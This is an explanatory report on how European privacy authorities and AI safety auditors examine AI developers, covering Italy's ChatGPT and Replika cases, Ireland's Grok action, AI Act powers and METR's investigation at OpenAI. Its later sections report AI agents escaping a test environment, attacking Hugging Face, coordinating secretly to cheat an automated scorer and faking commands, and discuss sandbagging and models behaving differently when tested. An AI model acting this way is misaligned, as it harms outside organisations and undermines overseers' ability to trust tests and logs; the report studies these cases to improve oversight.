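OpenAI ran its campaign on the day of the deadline. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, gave an interview to the business supplement of *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*. It also put up a page on its website and proposed an educational video, which the Garante would help make and publish through its own channels.

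The Garante objected strongly on 18 May, because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand, and gave the company one day to send a better plan. OpenAI asked for more time, and on 23 May it offered to arrange messages on national television and radio about how it trained ChatGPT, the personal data this involved, and people's rights. A month later the Garante replied that it had too little information to judge the planned social media activity, and that the newspaper and television plans were below its expectations. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo. This dispute accounted for more than a third of the €15 million fine, which was later annulled.

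OpenAI had skipped a step that the order required, but the Garante had also written a condition that was hard to check. The order specified the campaign's subject and media, but not how many people it should reach or how long it should run. If the order had required, for example, that half of Italian adults remember the message in an independent survey, both sides would have known what was enough to comply.

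OpenAI answered the seven conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy within 17 days. The two that fell due after its return took much longer, and one was never settled. Those two required more work, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but an authority loses most of its leverage once the service is running again. A daily penalty, like Belgium's for training on sensitive chats, is one way to keep some pressure on the company.

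### Ireland goes to court over Grok

In August 2024 Ireland's DPC asked the High Court to prohibit X from training Grok on users' public posts. It was the first time the DPC had used its power under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. X pledged on 8 August to stop, and the following month it made the pledge permanent and the DPC ended the case. The DPC said X had trained on the posts from 7 May to 1 August, Smalley reported in *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*.

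X gave the court undertakings, which are formal promises that a court can enforce. They bind a company far more firmly than a press statement. The undertakings also ended the case before any judge ruled on whether the training was lawful.

How much X promised is less clear. Smalley describes a permanent end to processing European users' data for Grok. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* refers more narrowly to "specified personal data". If that means only the posts X used between May and August, X could still train on newer ones, which would help explain why the DPC opened another inquiry eight months later. Neither account mentions an order to delete or retrain a Grok model.

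Privacy campaigners who complained to the Italian authority soon after the August hearing told a longer story. They based it on what they understood the parties to have said in court, and some of it was guesswork, so it shouldn't be confused with a finding by the court or the DPC. On their account:

- X itself had concluded that the training was high-risk, and had been consulting the DPC about it since September 2023.
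- X started on 7 May 2024 without telling the public, and apparently without telling the DPC.
- X introduced the safeguards it had discussed with the DPC on 16 July, 70 days after it started.
- "Technical problems" then kept X from applying those safeguards as agreed.

The campaigners did not know what the technical problems were. They assumed the safeguards consisted of an opt-out switch, which took seven steps to reach and at first existed only in the browser version of X. They also could not tell whether X's August promise covered posts it had already fed into its systems.

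An auditor could settle most of this with records that X should have: the start time of each training run, the list of accounts excluded from it, and the software release that introduced the switch. If some users got the switch only after a training run had used their posts, it came too late to protect them in that run, regardless of what X and the DPC had agreed.

In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission returned to the question of whether the training was lawful and opened an inquiry. The inquiry also covers purpose limitation, the rule that restricts companies from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions and the Commission was still gathering information. The court action stopped the training within weeks, but 20 months into the inquiry, no decision is publicly known on whether X should have been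 allowed to start it.

### Ireland's talks before launch

The Data Protection Commission does much of its work on AI through supervision, meaning voluntary talks with companies, which it calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and had assessed thousands of pages of documents. Its list of companies includes Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. It also includes DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's owners had told Italy that European law did not apply to them.

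Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, the DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements of all kinds in 2025, including 498 with multinational technology companies, and initiated 57% of the total.

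Early talks can achieve things that a fine can't. Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission* reported that Google agreed to delay its Gemini chatbot and make changes after consulting the DPC. A company that drops a dataset before training doesn't have to remove the data from the model later. If the DPC had opened 180 formal inquiries instead, it would probably still be working on the first few dozen products.

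But outsiders can see very little of this. Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, but the DPC calls them recommendations in its own headings, and a company can decline a recommendation. Some companies had kept quiet about their AI for reasons they thought legitimate, such as not helping fraudsters evade a detection system. The DPC replied that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to tell them before the processing starts.

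As with LinkedIn, the DPC insists that its talks do not give a company "carte blanche or advance approval" (quoted in Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*). X had apparently been consulting the DPC for eight months when it began training Grok on users' posts.

### The promises of 4 December 2026

Most recently, these talks led companies to promise not to train on private messages that AI agents can access. The promises came very quickly, since the Data Protection Commission had raised its concerns with the companies only "in recent weeks". Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, and talks on that subject are continuing.

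Speed was especially valuable here. The DPC reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but someone who writes to an agent's user may not know the agent exists, so only the developer can protect them, by leaving their messages out of the training data.

The statement names no companies and doesn't include the text of their promises. A reader can't tell whether a promise covers an agent's summary of an email, or an email that a user pastes into a chat. The DPC also declared that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. This was a statement rather than a formal decision, so no court has tested that view, and companies outside the talks have promised nothing. The DPC says it will make sure that companies keep their promises, but doesn't say how.

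The DPC has reason to be careful. During a formal inquiry, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been stored there. The DPC opened another inquiry and inspected TikTok's offices in November. TikTok may have made an honest mistake, but the DPC learned of it only because the company checked and reported what it found.

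| Method | Time to a first result | What binds the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's emergency stop of ChatGPT | 29 days from the stop to OpenAI's answers | A published order with deadlines | Notices, forms and the age gate, but not what happens to an objection |
| Ireland's court action over Grok | X pledged to stop in the same month | Undertakings to the High Court | Whether the opt-out switch exists, but not which posts X used |
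| Ireland's talks on AI agents | Weeks | Commitments that the DPC has described but not quoted | Almost nothing |

Of these approaches, talks with companies seem to be the best at preventing harm, but they also leave the least evidence that anyone prevented it. The DPC could fix much of this problem while keeping the informality that companies like. It could publish each company's name, the wording it agreed to and the date, and ask the company for one piece of evidence, such as a list of the data sources for its next training run.

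### Age checks as a control that anyone can test

Age checks are easier to examine than training data because a tester can open an account and try to get past them. The check OpenAI introduced in April 2023 asked new users for their date of birth. A tester can confirm in a minute that it refuses someone who enters a date that makes them 12, but can't learn from this how many 12-year-olds enter a false birth date.

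The Garante wanted a stronger age check. On 31 May OpenAI listed several possibilities: an outside company, Italy's public digital identity system, AI, credit cards combined with another check, and questions to confirm a parent's consent. It pointed out that Europe had no common position on age checks. The Garante replied that choosing a method was the company's job.

On 29 September OpenAI chose Yoti, a specialist in age checks that would pass none of the data to OpenAI. Users could verify themselves once in Yoti's app with an identity document and a photo, scan a document and take a matching selfie, or let software estimate their age from a selfie alone. OpenAI said the estimates were off by 1.79 years on average.

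With an average error of 1.79 years, the number of children who pass as adults depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. The standard deviation is then about 2.24 years, and someone who has just turned 16 would pass a cut-off of 18 about 19% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 21 would reduce this to roughly 1%, but two-thirds of people who have just turned 20 would also fail and need to show a document. The software may also do worse than its average on teenagers or on some ethnic groups. An auditor should ask for the cut-off and for the error at each age near it.

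### Italy's second look at Replika

When the Garante blocked Replika on 2 February 2023, the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, although its maker, Luka, meant it for adults. Luka maintained that the mobile app had already kept under-18s out, but the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) rejected that and found that Replika had no age check of any kind when it was blocked.

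In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. These included an age gate and a cooling-off period to stop a child the gate had refused from immediately trying again with a different birthday. Luka wrote on 14 July that it had met all six. It would enforce the cooling-off period for 24 hours by recognising the account details and leaving a cookie in the browser.

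The Garante later tried the system out, and reported the results in its 2025 decision:

- After signing up with a false date of birth, a user could change it to the real one in the profile settings and carry on, even if the real date made the user a minor.
- A user whom the gate had refused could open a private browsing window, enter a new email address and register straight away. The address didn't even have to exist.
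- The chatbot asked a user to confirm their age if the user stated outright that they were under 18, but not in response to less direct signs.
- A user could mark a conversation as inappropriate, but the testers could not see whether this had any effect.

A careful reader of Luka's July letter could have predicted the second result. A private window doesn't carry over the old cookie, and a new email address means new account details, so using both defeats both parts of the safeguard. The third result is more debatable, because Luka had promised to react when users identified themselves as minors, which is roughly what the app did, and the Garante's 2023 condition mentioned language analysis only as optional.

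These tests needed no special access, and a single success was enough to prove each loophole, so they took much less work than showing that a chatbot never repeats a false claim. But they couldn't check what happens after a user presses the button for reporting conversations, which only someone inside Luka could find out.

The Garante fined Luka for the app as it was in February 2023, and used the later tests to decide what still had to change. It gave the company 30 days to fix its age checks and its privacy policy, which was still available only in English, and 60 days to report back. It accepted that Luka had already corrected its description of its legal bases. Luka's DPIA was undated and unsigned, so the company could not use it to prove that it had chosen a legal basis before the block. A missing date had also hurt OpenAI's defence.

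Luka did not respond to the charges or ask for a hearing, but it has appealed. The Garante's published copy leaves out the fine while the appeal is pending. Luka had earlier claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which could have moved the case to the Dutch authority, but it never named the Dutch company or supplied any documents. Without documents, Luka would struggle to repeat the argument that won OpenAI's case in Rome.

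### What can happen to an unlawfully trained model

All these changes affect a chatbot's surroundings or its future training, so they don't remove a model that a company has already trained on data it had no right to use. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB left the choice of remedy to national authorities, which must pick one that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. They can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If erasing that part isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

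The opinion also covers models that still contain personal data and haven't been deleted. If the company that trained the model goes on to use it, an authority has to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use. The unlawful training may weigh against a company that relies on legitimate interests to run the chatbot. A different company that deploys the model should make its own appropriate check of how the developer trained it, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. A small business that rents a chatbot can't check this in much depth, and the EDPB accepts that how much a company checks should depend on the risks.

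No European authority is publicly known to have ordered a company to delete a chatbot's model. But in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos.

An authority is unlikely to make a similar order against a frontier developer, at least for a breach that concerns a small part of the data, because the order must be proportionate. Deleting the model would take a service away from millions of people and might cost the company more than the largest fine the GDPR allows. An authority could more easily justify deleting a small model that a company had fine-tuned mainly on sensitive chats, because the company could fine-tune the original model again without those chats.

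A deletion order would also be hard to check. A company may hold copies of the model's weights in several data centres, in backups and in compressed versions for cheaper hardware. It may also have trained newer models on the old one's answers. If it released the weights publicly, it can't recall them. An authority would need an inventory of every copy and every derived model before it gave the order, because it can't tell from outside whether a company has deleted a model or only stopped using it.

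## What safety auditors can demand from model developers

Confirming that a company has deleted or changed a model requires access inside the company. Privacy authorities can demand this access, while safety auditors usually need the developer's permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had legal powers under the EU's AI Act to examine the safety of AI models.

The table compares the three. Its example of an invited auditor is METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026.

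| | Privacy authority | European Commission | Invited auditor (METR at OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiner | National law, under the GDPR | The AI Act; the Commission can appoint outside experts | The developer, by agreement |
| What it can compel | Information, access to personal data, entry to premises | Documents, information, access to models | Nothing |
| Training data | Yes | Probably, through a request for information | Outside the agreed scope |
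| Weights | Probably, if it needs them | Yes | No; METR could not even query the main model |
| Logs | Yes | Probably, through a request for information | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board |
| Who has to prove what | The company must prove that it complied | The company must document its work on risks; the Commission must substantiate a concern before it requests measures against a systemic risk | Nobody has a duty to prove anything |
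| What the public sees | Sometimes a full decision, often nothing | No decision yet; business secrets stay confidential | A report that OpenAI could redact |
| Sanction | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; a ban on using the data | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

So far, the investigators with the strongest powers haven't obtained the best evidence. Italy used its legal powers and got mostly written answers and a few documents from OpenAI. METR had no power to compel disclosure, but it received the agents' own records of their actions and reasoning.

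### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. In each request, the Commission must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

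If the answers aren't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among its examples of these risks. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by issuing an alert.

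The Act mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the developer may not impose limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

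That list doesn't include training data. The Commission could probably still get the data, because the list isn't exhaustive and the Commission has a separate power to request information. But a company that wanted to resist could point to the omission.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would track the Commission's access. Otherwise, the company might recognise the Commission's queries and send them to a more cautious version of the model, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

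After an evaluation, the Commission can act on its findings. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, covers measures to reduce a systemic risk and, at the extreme, restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, which resembles Italy's emergency stop of ChatGPT. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding. This would clearly improve on the promises about private messages that Ireland's DPC obtained in December 2026, at least if the Commission publishes the wording.

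Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine is lower than the GDPR's but that the Commission imposes it directly. Italy's authority lost jurisdiction partway through a case because the company had opened an office in another country, and that cannot happen to the Commission.

The AI Office may have too few skilled staff to use all these powers. Employee-level access to a frontier model is of little use without people who know what to do with it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

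The August 2027 deadline for older models' training summaries also generally applies to their developers' other obligations, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

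Reuters reported in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

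On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the scientific panel that the office's first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but she didn't name the companies.

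A developer can easily answer the question about test environments in good faith and still be wrong. OpenAI had meant its agents to be fully isolated from one another, and in June it might well have told the Commission that they were. Italy's written questions were also open to sincere but wrong answers. The Commission would have to run its own tests to find out whether a developer's containment works.

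On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, neither investigation is publicly known to have formally opened.

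Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request information, evaluate models and request measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

### Does the law cover a model under test?

The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's research exemption. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes the exemption, which covers models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Under one of the Act's recitals, the definition of a general-purpose model should also not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. A company has to comply once it releases such a model.

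Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Whether the exemption applies may differ from model to model. METR found that an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had not intended this model for production, so the exemption might well cover it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly by the time METR reported. If it was already public in July, it would be hard to describe it as still awaiting release.

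Even for the internal model, a lot depends on the word "sole", because a company could use a research model to write training data for its products. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't allow it to investigate this, but the Commission can ask about it.

The argument that the AI Act doesn't cover research is stronger than OpenAI's claim in Italy that the GDPR didn't yet apply when it launched ChatGPT, because the Act explicitly exempts research. The exemption is reasonable, since a university lab shouldn't have to file a risk assessment for every prototype. But it is poorly suited to agents that can reach the internet, because they can harm outsiders before release.

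### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public example of what an invited auditor can find out after an incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which METR had not seen in advance. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both reports and matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

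On 29 July, the two sides agreed that METR would answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

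The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI employees in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request more data, which proved very important. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out the sample's limits, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board.

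METR then checked whether the larger collection was complete. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. Any auditor who has to rely on a company's selection of records could use this method if they have a second source to compare the records with.

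METR could establish from this evidence that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

METR couldn't establish whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. METR couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

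The records themselves weren't fully reliable. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked as small experiments in fooling the scorer. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

METR had far too much text for three people to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

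OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions.

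Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One said the report was not independent in any sense and wanted the law to require such investigations, with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice. The complaint about the terms is fair, although the report is still damaging to OpenAI, because it describes 700 of the company's agents attacking another company.

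The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

### How much access is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access, which means querying a model without seeing its internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need to see those workings so that they can attack the model more effectively, interpret it better and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for information about how the developer built the model.

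*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but does not settle when auditors need more. It emphasises that querying works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice.

That last advantage is real but overstated, because the company may give customers a different version or different settings. Fine-tuning can also hide what a model is able to produce, as the memorisation experiments on ChatGPT showed.

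*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, which defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Auditors have to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Length | Main access | When auditors could do it, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | Already |
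| 2: moderate | At least months | Partial access to a model's internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related communications | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

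Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of audit for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Both checks would also have helped the Garante.

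METR's investigation doesn't fit this scheme well. It was shorter than a typical first-level audit, but it included interviews and a very large collection of logs. Italy's investigation lasted much longer, but its investigators had much less access. An audit report should state both how long the audit lasted and what access the auditors had, since one doesn't determine the other.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

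Developers can reasonably resist giving auditors deep access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and every additional person with access adds some risk.

The Commission's power to switch off logging makes a theft harder to notice, because security teams normally rely on those logs. The regulation limits the power to what is necessary for the evaluation. It would be sensible for the Commission to keep its own log of everything its experts open, and to let the developer inspect it if something goes missing.

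Trade secrets are harder to handle, because they can be the facts a reader needs. Details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model might have helped explain the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had METR remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, and publishing a summary while the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but METR's trouble with its analysis agents is a good reason to be cautious about that.

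Rules to protect independence could exclude some of the most experienced people. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's arrangement with OpenAI could therefore count against METR. Few people have examined a frontier developer's internal records, and most of them probably did so under an agreement with the developer.

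Cost is the largest companies' weakest objection. METR's $400,000 in computing and nine researchers' time are small expenses for OpenAI. They would be much harder for a small developer to afford, and costs rise with every level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues accept that a cheaper audit can be the right choice if a mistaken conclusion would do little harm.

### What carries over from the privacy cases

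Safety auditors need a clear mandate, much as data protection investigators do. METR settled its questions and dates before it began, so nobody could later dispute what it was allowed to do. But agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, the last date METR could investigate. An auditor should negotiate the right to extend its scope if the evidence leads outside it.

Dated records matter at least as much here as they did in Italy. OpenAI's agents caused an outage on 4 July, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It approved a restart of the experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating without permission again. A safety auditor would want the dated record of the restart's approval, the names of the people who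 gave it, and the evidence they had about the earlier messages. METR's agreement didn't cover the company's handling of the incident, so we can't tell from its report whether the restart was a reasonable mistake or a careless one.

The duty to prove compliance would also help here. If OpenAI had to show that it had assessed the risk before restarting, a missing assessment would count against the company, and an auditor wouldn't have to reconstruct what its managers were thinking. The AI Act moves some way in this direction by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The duty works best for questions about conduct, because a company can prove that it ran a test on a certain date much more easily than that a model is safe.

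### Where the comparison fails

Privacy authorities can often wait for something to go wrong before they act, but nobody can do that with a biological attack. When the man in Trondheim complained about ChatGPT's murder story, there was still time to stop the chatbot from repeating it.

Testing for rare failures is also much harder. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean answers rule out failure rates above about 0.01%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, there could still be 1,000 failures daily. That might be tolerable for wrong birth dates, but a single failure could be too many for instructions that help someone make a weapon. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the model can give such help with its safeguards removed, and then examine the safeguards separately.

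Some dangers don't appear when an auditor tests one agent at a time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and the attack resulted from their cooperation. Privacy tests don't really have this problem, since a chatbot that reveals someone's phone number does so in a single answer.

A more basic difference is that a model may behave differently when tested, whereas training data stays the same when an auditor opens the file. A model that detects signs of an evaluation may perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it usually does. Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean answers are then evidence about ordinary use, and the highest failure rate consistent with the results rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, clean answers give no evidence about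 ordinary use, however many there are. Auditors usually don't know what share of their tests a model recognises, which is a strong argument for giving them access to its internals.

Models can also tamper with the evidence. Just as an auditor in the privacy cases had to consider whether the company might have backdated a document, METR had to consider whether the agents had edited their own transcripts. Developers should therefore copy logs in real time to a system the agents can't reach, and record cryptographic hashes of the copies so that auditors can detect later changes.

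The pace of AI development may be the hardest problem. Data protection investigators can ask whether OpenAI had a legal basis for processing personal data on 30 November 2022, and the answer won't change. But a finding that a model can't carry out a cyberattack may stop being true when the developer gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

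Legal procedures are much slower. METR published about six weeks after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, while the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies almost five months after the attack. The Commission must also give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. This pace is reasonable for a penalty, but too slow to keep a dangerous model off the market. To do that, the Commission would have to use its emergency powers, and it would need some evidence of a breach before the release.

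## A worked safety audit of a claim about training data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, said on 23 October 2026 that it had removed dangerous material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it without Moonshot's filters. An auditor of such a claim has to check much the same things that the Garante left unchecked when OpenAI said it had excluded websites full of personal data. No outside audit of Moonshot's claim is publicly known, so the audit below is hypothetical, but the claim and its numbers are real.

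### What Moonshot said

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the announcement's section on hacking. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security content in its mid-training data, which developers use between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model's successful attempts. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

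Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for K3, the predecessor, and for a rival model.

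| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent on a test of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The last column is an inference, because neither account gives the number of tasks. All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, and the only totals below 100 that fit are multiples of 21.

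The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A headline such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) is accurate only compared with a version Moonshot never released. The released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

The claim also covers less of the training than it seems to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so Moonshot had already finished the pre-training. According to NVIDIA, which also offers K3, the model card does not disclose K3's pre-training datasets. K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned from hacking forums or exploit code in those datasets. Post-training normally follows mid-training too, so Moonshot must have either repeated the mid-training or started from an earlier copy of K3, and an auditor should ask which it did.

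### What to request

| Step | Evidence | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The dated approval, the alternatives considered and the rule for release | Compare the dates with the start of training and the first test results | The rule first appears after the 81% score |
| Filter | Its definition, settings and measured miss rate | Run it on harmful documents that its developers have never seen | Moonshot can say how much it removed but not how much it missed |
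| Data | The final training files, with fingerprints made before training | Take a random sample and run targeted searches | Exploit guides turn up, or the fingerprints don't match |
| Logs | Every file and task the run used, and every saved copy of the weights | Compare them with the filtered files | The released model descends from a copy that had already trained on the removed data |
| Behaviour | Both versions of the model, the test tasks and all attempts | Repeat the test with new tasks, more attempts and some fine-tuning | The gap between the versions disappears |

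### The decision and the filter

Moonshot gave a reason for the removal that an auditor can check. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the overall frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Few developers state a release rule this specific. But if Moonshot wrote it after seeing the 81% score, it may only describe the result. The auditor should ask what score would have stopped the release, and look for a document written before the test that states that score.

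The date also matters because a filter can't undo earlier training. If Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability during training and only then decided to remove the security data, it would have had to go back to a copy of the weights from before the model trained on that data.

The filter's definition is likely to cause more argument. "Security-related" could include working exploit code, lectures on storing passwords safely and software update notes. A broad filter may leave the model worse at writing secure programs, while a narrow one may keep a tutorial on debugging the Linux kernel that teaches many of the same skills as an exploit guide. The auditor should ask for borderline examples and check whether two specialists classify them the same way.

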